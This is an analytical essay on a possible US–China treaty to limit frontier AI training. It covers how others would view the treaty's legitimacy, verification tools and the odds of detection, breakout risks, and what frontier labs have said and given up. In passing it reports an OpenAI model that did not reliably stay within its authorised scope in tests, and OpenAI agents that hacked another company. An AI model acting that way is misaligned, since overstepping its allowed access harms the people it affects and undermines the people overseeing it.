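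Using force against outsiders would probably cause the most anger, since they never agreed to the rules. The founders could limit themselves to trade measures unless an independent panel found a serious danger and a broad majority of members approved an attack. But the vote would take time, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass MIRI's ceiling within hours. The panel would therefore have to act while an outsider was still assembling a large cluster, which takes months or years. At that stage it would have less evidence of what the outsider intended to do with the cluster.

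### Unease over the Shenzhen meeting

The meeting of Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin on 19 November gave smaller states reason to worry about decisions made without them. It unnerved those that feared the three men wanted to divide the world into spheres of influence and might settle Ukraine's future without consulting Kyiv or Europe, according to an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. *Xi, Trump and Putin begin unprecedented summit in China* (2026), an AFP report in Al-Monitor, describes "alarm and derision".

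Germany's chancellor derided the trilateral summit in Shenzhen as nothing more than a photo opportunity, according to Gândul's *Ce rămâne după summitul trilateral din Shenzhen*. Eyal (2026) wrote in *Trump-Xi-Putin summit* that it felt like political theatre. Analysts found the leaders' joint "Declaration Toward Peace" vague, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

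According to Gândul, the three leaders said in their declaration that they want to narrow the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court, which more than a hundred countries have joined but none of theirs has. They also promised to reform the UN but did not make clear how, and Russia has opposed permanent Security Council seats for Germany and Japan. Governments that care about the court could reasonably expect the three countries to treat them similarly over AI.

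This is still weak evidence about an AI agreement. The reports describe fears about Ukraine and spheres of influence, and neither news agency names a government that objected to common AI rules. Some governments may also have been dismissive in November because the meeting produced few results, and a treaty with inspectors and sanctions might alarm them.

### Could a safe outcome earn acceptance later?

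Supporters of a two-power start can reply that people will forgive how the treaty was made if it keeps them safe. The history of the NPT partly supports this. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. In 1995 the NPT's members agreed to extend it indefinitely, which suggests that most of them had come to value it. However, the United States lobbied hard for the extension, and the nuclear powers made new promises to get it, including a ban on nuclear tests that has still not come into force.

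Success would be harder to see with superintelligence. The absence of a catastrophe could mean that the treaty had worked or that the danger had never been real. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the danger was real when the treaty began would have no reason to raise that estimate after ten quiet years, but they would notice the cancelled projects and the inspectors. A lighter agreement could show results sooner, because a government would notice the benefit when it received a useful warning about an AI incident.

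Timing is also a problem, because states would have to accept inspections and give up chips in the first year, before there were any results to judge. In the meantime, the founders could publish evidence of the danger, such as failed safety tests and violations that inspectors had caught. They could also set a time limit, as the NPT originally did, but perhaps of five years instead of 25, so that members could leave or renegotiate if the results disappointed them. This would make the treaty less binding, but a government that doubts the founders has more reason to join for five years than permanently.

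I think the reply is therefore reasonable for incident warnings and shared tests, and much weaker for a halt.

### Principle or price

Governments rarely admit that they are bargaining, and many have mixed motives. Binder and Heupel's *Rising Powers, UN Security Council Reform, and the Failure of Rhetorical Coercion* examines the arguments that Brazil, Germany, India and Japan made in 2005 for permanent seats on the Security Council. The four persuaded neither the permanent members nor the wider UN. A more representative Council may well be fairer, but that does not mean these four countries should have the new seats, and rivals such as Pakistan and Italy had obvious reasons to disagree.

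The most useful evidence of a government's motives would be its response to a procedural change that gave it no special advantage. For example, the founders could rotate council seats by region, which might leave India waiting years for its turn. If India then dropped its opposition, its objection to a duopoly was probably sincere. It probably wanted status if it instead lost interest in fair representation as soon as it was offered a permanent seat.

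A state's record with other treaties also helps show whether its objection is sincere. India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all its members, and destroyed its own stockpile under international inspection. This suggests that its complaint about unequal obligations in the NPT was partly sincere, though chemical weapons mattered less to its security than nuclear ones. But Prime Minister Manmohan Singh said in 2009 that India could join the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state, which would have kept the unequal obligations and moved India into the favoured group.

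A state's silence is harder to interpret, because a state that depends on American chips may sign without complaint and still resent every inspection. The United States and China would learn more from how it acted once it felt safe to refuse, for example whether it still enforced the rules after finding another chip supplier.

Researchers could test voters more directly by showing people the same AI treaty, with the same limits and expected benefits, and randomly varying whether the United States and China had written it alone or with twenty other states. They could also vary how much money the respondent's country received. If people disliked the two-power version however large the payment, they would be objecting to how the treaty was written. If a modest payment made the two versions equally popular, the United States and China could probably buy most of the acceptance they needed.

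## Whether the parties could trust one another to comply

Even a government that did not mind who wrote the treaty would want to know that the others were complying. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes the same assurance problem but thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and brakes that the parties could enforce.

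The September arrangements include no means of verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. In mid-November the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Such contact may be enough for a hotline, but a limit on training AI models would need much more.

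### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors must check that the computing work a country declares follows the rules, and that the country isn't secretly doing other large-scale computing, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. A country that wants to cheat will look for the weakest point, so even excellent monitoring of declared sites achieves little if the country can hide a large cluster.

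Chips are the easiest thing to check. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start doing this immediately if they let inspectors in. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could also cross-check the number of chips that countries declare against memory makers' sales records. If, for example, memory makers had sold enough for 2 million AI chips but countries had declared only 1.8 million, inspectors would have up to 200,000 chips to look for, though some of the gap might be faulty chips or unused stock.

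Finding out what a chip is doing is much harder. An inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group. One method is to repeat part of the work. A lab would save copies of a model during training, and inspectors would pick one at random, re-run the training from that point in a data centre both sides trusted, and check whether they got the next saved copy. If the lab's records were accurate and accounted for nearly all of its chips' running time, it could not have fitted in a forbidden training run.

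Labs would be very unlikely to give foreign inspectors their code and data. But cryptographers have developed ways for one party to run an agreed program on private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, as Lawfare explains. The program might add up the operations in a training run and report only whether the total was below the limit. Recent Nvidia chips offer a related feature, confidential computing, at a limited scale. Scher and Thiergart warn that this feature may not be secure enough against a determined government.

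Another option is a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case, known as a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test, after which engineers could fit it to existing chips. A serious programme that began then might be finishing about now. But *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and European researchers, still describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

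Checking compliance through human sources takes less preparation. Employees could report violations through a protected channel, and inspectors could interview them separately and compare their answers. Intelligence agencies can gather information without the other side's permission. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

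| Method | What it could reveal | When it could be ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips stay in place | Immediately, if governments grant access | Does not show what the chips are doing |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Soon, with little preparation | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and plans to cheat | Now | Other states cannot easily check the findings |
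| Confidential computing | Whether an agreed test ran on the right model | Now, at a limited scale | State hackers may defeat it |
| FlexHEG processors | What each chip has been doing | One version after less than two years' work | Both sides must trust the design |
| Re-running declared training | Whether a lab's records are accurate | After years of development | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |

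Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that inspectors could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They consider a shared project much easier to verify, since members of a joint institution can see how it uses what they contribute. Their five-year estimate seems fairly cautious about the technology, because they assume algorithms will improve quickly and developers can spread training across many small sites. The estimate still depends on governments paying for the work and letting engineers install the equipment.

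### Why repeated checks matter

One inspection may miss a careful cheat, but the chance of detection grows with every check. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing a violation each month. The chance that they miss it for six months is 0.9^6, or 53%, so they catch 47% of violations that last that long. If the monthly chance is 30%, they catch 88%. Three methods with a 10% monthly chance each would together catch 85% in six months.

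These figures assume that every check is independent of the others, which is often wrong. Suppose half of all violations happen in declared data centres, where inspectors have a 60% monthly chance of spotting them, and the other half in hidden ones, where they have no chance. The average chance in the first month is still 30%, but after six months inspectors have caught only about half of the violations. More visits to the declared sites would hardly help, so inspectors would do better to add a method that can find hidden sites, such as tracking chip sales.

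Monthly checks are also too slow for some violations. A large cluster could take only hours to pass the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, so inspectors would have to monitor such clusters continuously.

Whether an 88% chance of being caught deters a government depends on how much it hopes to gain by cheating. If it values a successful breakout at ten times the penalty for a failed one, the expected gain from cheating exceeds the expected loss unless the chance of detection is above 91%. Verification is therefore more likely to deter a country that wants a commercial advantage than one that expects superintelligence to give it permanent dominance.

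Inspectors would also sometimes suspect parties that were complying. If they monitored 500 data centres and wrongly suspected 1% of them each month, they would have five false alarms a month to investigate. Governments would have to agree beforehand how to handle these, or a few faulty power meters could cause a diplomatic crisis.

### How better training methods weaken a limit

Inspectors' work would get harder every year as training methods improved. If the computation needed for a training run kept falling threefold a year, a run that takes 1,000 chips today would take 37 in three years. In just under four years it would take 16, few enough to stay outside the MIRI draft's system. The draft's restrictions on research would also be hard to enforce, because a few people with a good idea are much harder to detect than a warehouse full of chips.

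Distributed training causes a similar problem. Chips exchange huge amounts of data during training, so companies usually keep them close together, but researchers are getting better at splitting the work between distant sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each have as many chips as one site with 100,000. Scher and Thiergart expect a country breaking a treaty to split up its training this way to avoid notice. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

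One proposed countermeasure is to limit the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but have only a slow link to the outside. That link would be fast enough to send written answers to a chatbot's users but too slow for the data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the building, but not to anyone's code. The measure would become less effective if developers learned to train models with much less communication between chips.

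### Secrets and military uses

In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors could have settled doubtful cases, but they could also have spied. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

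Daley thinks the same conflict would be worse with AI. Records of chip use might show whether a lab keeps to a limit but also reveal how it trains its models, and better AI tools would extract more of both kinds of information from the same records. If the lab removes details to protect its secrets, it leaves more doubt about its compliance, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand more inspections. Paul Triolo similarly thinks the durability of the much lighter incident channel will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

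Each side would worry that the other had built a back door into the monitoring equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests fitting each AI chip with two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Staff from both blocs would watch the factories and test a random sample of devices. If they tested one device in a thousand and a cheat had tampered with 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one tampered device. The chance would be over 99% with 5,000 tampered devices but only 0.1% with one, and a single device might be enough to steal a model.

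A country that is ahead in AI may not want monitoring, even if the monitoring is perfectly secure. Daley argues that if a lead in AI turns into a lasting advantage, monitoring gives the rival a useful warning but gives the leading country very little. Trump seemed to think along these lines after the September summit, when he said, according to CBS News, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Monitoring is more attractive to a leading country that doubts its lead will last.

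Some of the most dangerous uses of AI are also valuable to armies and spies. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) mentions cyberattacks that exploit unknown software flaws, recruiting informants, and disrupting an enemy's AI systems. Werbach doubts that either country will give these up. Both also want AI for analysing intelligence, choosing targets and commanding forces. Harack and colleagues think that even after five years of effort, inspectors could verify rules on AI weapons only to a limited extent. A drone's software can change after an inspection, and an army would regard the inspection itself as spying. The understanding Bessent described, on human control of military decisions, would therefore be extremely hard to check, even if the two governments wrote it down.

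A treaty could limit the training of military AI models without restricting how armed forces use them. It would have to cover military data centres, because a secret site with 20,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling in about 35 hours. Inspectors might count the chips in these data centres and fit the slow links described above without seeing what the chips were working on. The armed forces could then run their existing models but not train a large new one. Each side would still learn how much computing power the other's armed forces had, which neither would like.

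### Breakout and a safe ending

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) considers how a limit on training might end. It assumes that the NATO states and China have signed and that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In September, Trump claimed the lead was at least a year, perhaps a year and a half.

On Finke's assumption, China would need about seven months of secret work at its earlier pace to catch up with a United States that had stopped. With a 10% monthly chance of detection, it would escape notice 48% of the time, and with a 30% chance, 8% of the time. The United States would already be ahead, so any secret progress it made would extend its lead from the first day. It would also gain more than China from withdrawing suddenly, provided that its chips and researchers were still in place. China would gain much from sudden withdrawal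 only if it had already prepared in secret or found a better training method. Inspectors would therefore need to watch for preparations, such as new power lines and unexplained chip purchases.

Many arms control treaties let members leave after a period of notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. Finke recommends four months' notice, mainly to protect members from a country outside the agreement. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could resume training before such a country overtook them. Four months is fairly short, since the Paris Agreement on climate change requires a year's notice and the Washington Naval Treaty required two. A longer period would give China more time to prepare if the United States announced it was leaving, but a member that felt in danger might cheat rather than wait that long.

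Finke found that none of the treaties he surveyed specified when its limits would no longer be needed. He proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If members had not accepted the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

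Ending the limit abruptly would be dangerous, because companies that expected it to end would build data centres in advance. If training also became three times as effective each year, a run after five years would be about 240 times as effective as one of the same size at the start. Finke would raise the limit gradually. If it doubled every six months, it would be 100 times as high after a little over three years, and members could stop the increases if a model proved dangerous.

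Choosing the conditions would also be difficult. If members required several years without a serious AI incident, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one. Finke would have governments approve the conditions, which might stop the new organisation from setting them too strictly or too loosely. But if the agreement ended whenever governments failed to agree, a country confident of winning the race could refuse every proposal and wait.

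### Whether the US would keep its word

Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether the United States would follow through after its president signed. The Senate might reject the treaty, as it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, three years after President Clinton signed it. An executive agreement would avoid that vote, but the next president could easily abandon it.

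Senate consent makes withdrawal less likely but doesn't rule it out. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and President George W. Bush took the United States out of it thirty years later without seeking the Senate's consent. The United States has joined the Paris Agreement, left, rejoined and left again as presidents changed. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a five-year agreement that began in 2027 would depend on his successor for most of those five years.

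Congress could make withdrawal harder. A 2023 law bars a president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested it. Congress could also write the training limits into domestic law, so that they would still apply to American labs after a president left the treaty, unless Congress repealed them.

The US government would also struggle to vouch for its own companies at present. No federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The main federal centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. Even a legal duty to report would not be enough, because reports from companies cannot replace outside oversight,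 as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns.

### Whether Beijing could enforce the rules

China's leaders can commit their country much faster than an American president can, but foreigners would find it harder to tell whether China was complying. Chinese regulators, courts and most of the press answer to the Communist Party, so they would be unlikely to expose cheating by the leadership. Chinese whistleblowers would also take greater risks than American ones. Washington would therefore probably want more technical monitoring in China than at home, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept such monitoring unless the same rules applied to both countries.

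Even leaders who intend to comply might fail to get the rules enforced. Lee and Hedlin note that in China several ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI, and no central body specialises in AI safety. A longer Slovenian version of their article, Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, adds that many of the best technical experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. So far, officials from two agencies have visited the labs to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models.

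Local officials could be a bigger obstacle, since growth and investment help their careers and a successful AI lab brings both. After Beijing launched a national plan against air pollution in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions or interfered with monitoring equipment. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton into air-quality sensors. Enforcement improved once the central government sent its own inspectors. A treaty could require Beijing to do the same for AI and to let foreign inspectors join them. This would help if a province disobeyed Beijing, but not if the central government itself decided to cheat.

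Some Chinese experts do want stronger proof. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on the website of Tsinghua University's security research centre, Dong calls for records that reveal tampering and safety tests that third parties can repeat, so that outsiders don't have to take the developer's word for what a model did. This suggests that Americans are not alone in wanting verification, although a commentary is not government policy.

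### What middle powers would see

Most other states could not check compliance for themselves, and the MIRI draft gives them no right to see what inspectors find. A Japanese minister might have to defend the treaty in parliament, or impose sanctions on a country accused of cheating, with only the word of the US and China as evidence.

Intelligence would be especially hard to accept on trust, because agencies rarely reveal their sources and, as Baker and colleagues note, third parties struggle to verify it. In 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that its intelligence showed Iraq was hiding banned weapons, but after the invasion American inspectors found no stockpiles. Middle powers will remember this if Washington and Beijing ask them to support action against a supposed secret data centre.

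The paired processors that Aarne and Petrie describe would give other states some protection, since each bloc would prevent the other from using its back doors. But those states would have to trust that the two blocs were not colluding. That seems a safe assumption while the United States and China are rivals. If the two ran a treaty together, though, each might ignore the other's violations, and other states might not find out for some time.

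Several middle powers would also have to admit inspectors. Daley points out that a working system would need the cooperation of other countries with AI chips and cloud services. A host such as the United Arab Emirates would have to let foreigners into sites that may hold its own government's data as well as American companies' secrets. In return, it could ask for the same number of inspections per thousand chips in Texas and Guizhou as in Abu Dhabi, and for a share of the findings. If Washington and Beijing refused both, the host would give up secrets without learning whether anyone else was complying.

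### Third states as inspectors and evaluators

Middle powers could also do some of the checking. Harack and colleagues discuss a neutral data centre where the parties could run tests on sensitive material without revealing it to one another. Singapore might be a suitable host, since it has good relations with the US and China and its own AI safety institute. Engineers from both sides would have to examine the equipment before installation, and staff from each would probably stay on site, because the host could otherwise copy data or cut off the power.

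From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on ways for a state without nuclear weapons to confirm that another had dismantled a warhead, without learning how to build one. They developed a device that measured radiation from a sealed container and showed only a green or red light. An AI inspector could likewise receive only a yes or no answer about a training run. But the two countries are close allies and used a mock weapon, so their exercises did not show whether rivals would accept the method for real weapons.

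The Korean armistice of 1953 is a more discouraging precedent. It set up a commission of four states to check that neither side brought in new forces or weapons. The UN side nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the other side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Both sides accepted the inspectors but soon accused each other of obstructing them or using them to spy, and the inspection teams withdrew from the ports in 1956. Third states can observe only what the main parties let them see, so inspectors under an AI treaty would need a guaranteed right of entry.

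Testing models may be the easier role. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes build verification capacity together. Britain's institute has the money and experience, but Britain shares intelligence closely with the United States, so Beijing would hardly consider it neutral. A team might be more acceptable if some members came from countries that Washington chose and others from countries that Beijing chose, but each extra country would add to the risk of theft. The team could reduce that risk by running tests at a site that nobody could take data out of and sending all members only the results.

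Governments could start developing verification methods before there is a treaty, since most of them will take years to develop. A middle power that had already helped build and test these methods would be harder to leave out when the US and China chose the inspectors.

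## What would lead frontier labs to support a treaty

Frontier labs hold most of the records and equipment that inspectors would need to see, and they employ many of the people who could explain them. No lab has had to accept or refuse a US–China treaty, so the best evidence of how labs would respond is what they have said about slowing down since July 2026 and what they have given up to do it.

### What the labs have said

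On 28 July, more than 1,200 people at leading labs, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They fear that once AI automates AI research, progress could outrun anyone's ability to control it, and they note that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing this work. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz stresses that the signatories want the means to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now, which made the statement easy to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it (Willison, 2026).

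Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting outside evaluators in every lab, letting labs in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and then trying to coordinate with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels for this last step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei's proposal is probably the closest the head of a frontier lab has come to proposing a treaty.

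But Amodei also wants to widen the American lead through chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In a second essay, on 30 November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first (Associated Press, via WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic's essay on how US–China competition might look in 2028 also argues that democracies must lead. A Chinese negotiator would notice that Amodei wants China both to slow down and to stay behind.

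Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the five principles for American law that the second essay proposes. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones. Independent evaluators would work inside the labs. A lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Safety standards would rise with a model's abilities.

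Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the September essay and promised evaluators the same access. Three days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and a requirement that labs demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new threshold. OpenAI also described the assurance problem, complaining that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

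OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and has published its own scores to encourage other labs to do the same. Perplexity is a useful start, but a lab can make a model much better at long tasks through reinforcement learning without lowering its perplexity. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all. A treaty would probably need several measures, and labs would argue over each one.

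Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also supported Amodei in September, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", does not commit xAI to anything. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a source hostile to Amodei's plan. Those releases suggest that Google will not slow down before its rivals do, though Hassabis might still want a slowdown that also bound them.

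Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported. But on 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of the MAIM proposal, wrote that he could hardly imagine people controlling unconstrained recursive self-improvement, and criticised the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he did not say whether his criticism covered Meta. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang said Zuckerberg wants all labs to use most of their computing power to serve customers, and much less to make AI improve itself. A treaty could include such a rule, and it would suit Meta, which has billions of users to serve.

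### Chinese labs and open-weight developers

None of these statements comes from a Chinese developer. The Chinese company Zhipu did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. But Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's September proposals an attempt to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto quotes it. A Chinese executive who publicly agreed with Amodei would contradict that line, so the Chinese labs' silence is weak evidence of what they think.

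An equal ceiling on training might suit Chinese labs fairly well, because they have fewer chips than their American rivals and would lose less from a rule that made extra chips useless. A limit on publishing models would be much harder for them to accept, because many of them publish their models to win users abroad. Open-weight developers elsewhere have the same concern. Many of Amodei's principles also assume that the developer keeps control of the model. A 90-day wait, for instance, would achieve little if anyone could download a model on the first day and use it to build another. Willison reports that Anthropic did not sign a July open letter defending open-weight models, though it said it had never advocated banning them.

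Mistral, which publishes some of its models, accepted outside evaluation by signing the Paris Call. Such companies would probably support testing before publication, but nothing stricter. A treaty would have to require more than that for dangerous models, because nobody can recall a model once it is published.

### A worked assurance game

Suppose two labs each decide whether to slow down or race. The table shows one lab's payoff, in arbitrary units that combine profit with everything else it cares about, including safety.

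| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab slows down | 4 | 0 |
| This lab races | 3 | 2 |

Both labs would rather slow down together than race. If the rival slows down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Slowing down is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least two-thirds. A lab that put the chance at 60% would race, even though it would prefer that both slow down.

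Now suppose a treaty penalises a lab that races alone, so that it gets 1 instead of 3. Racing is then worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p*, and the lab slows down if *p* is at least 40%. It can therefore comply even if it thinks its rival is somewhat more likely to race than to slow down. If inspectors catch only half of violations, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same average effect.

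If racing alone has a payoff of 5, a lab does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will slow down. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival slows down, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position. A penalty of 4 would cut the payoff from racing alone to 1, and a lab would again do better by slowing down if it were more than 40% confident that its rival would too.

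The confidence a lab needs in each rival rises quickly with the number of rivals. Suppose a lab has five rivals that decide independently, and any one of them can spoil a slowdown by racing. The lab would need about 92% confidence that each rival will slow down to be two-thirds sure that all five will. With the penalty in place, about 83% confidence in each would be enough. Real labs watch and copy one another, so their decisions are not independent, but the calculation helps explain why labs want rules that cover everyone.

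The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard. In one scenario, Trust, both would like to pause but each fears that the other won't. In another, Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Which scenario the labs are in depends largely on what they think they would win. The newspaper's writer thinks Amodei assumes Subversion and tries to solve it with chip controls. In the model, though, the laggard stops when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence about dangerous behaviour with Chinese labs, an idea that gets one sentence in Amodei's essay, might therefore do more for a treaty than another export control.

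Labs, or at least American labs as a group, may also lose less by slowing down alone than they assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. A US slowdown would leave them with less to copy. In the game, raising the payoff for slowing down alone from 0 to 1 cuts the required confidence from two-thirds to a half.

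If ChinaTalk is right, a US law could slow American labs without letting China quickly catch up. That helps the case for American regulation but has a mixed effect on support for a treaty, since the labs would have less need for an agreement with Beijing. A lead over China also wouldn't help OpenAI slow down if Anthropic kept going, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

### What the labs have given up

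A company can praise restraint without giving anything up, so actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of its support. The table gives rough judgements of the main actions.

| Act | Likely cost to the lab | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models | Weeks of lost progress | Little beyond its own account |
| OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales of a nearly finished product | That the model is not on sale, but not why |
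| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | At least six weeks | A mention in its share prospectus |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Embarrassing findings and some risk to secrets | METR's published reports |
| White House accord | Little so far | Whether auditors and committees exist |
| Anthropic's dropped pause pledge | None, since it removed a possible cost | The published policy |

OpenAI's restraint has probably been the most expensive. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal. However, OpenAI had good commercial reasons to be careful after its agents hacked another company. It also released the earlier GPT-6 Astra even though outside testers could not tell whether it was safe, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley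 can’t slow down AI on its own*. OpenAI's safety framework says it might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A treaty that bound the competitor would make that clause much less likely to apply.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date. It also found that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its 26 October prospectus. That disclosure makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but it also means Amodei presented an old decision as part of a new campaign.

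Anthropic's slowdown is small compared with how much it has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, WPXI reports. Even if all work had stopped for six weeks, a year at double speed would still bring about 77% more progress than a full year at the old speed.

Anthropic's record on pledges is uneven too. In February it dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Critics reasonably saw this as a retreat. In the game, though, the old promise meant slowing down whatever the rival did, which risked a payoff of 0. Dropping it is consistent with supporting a treaty,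 but it also shows that Anthropic's voluntary promises may not survive competition.

### Evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic has given outside evaluators more access than any other frontier lab. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly dispute the removals. Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing part of a risk report, needs permission to publish.

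OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are good choices but says their access falls short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If that becomes normal, the accord's weaker voluntary standard could replace the stronger one Altman promised.

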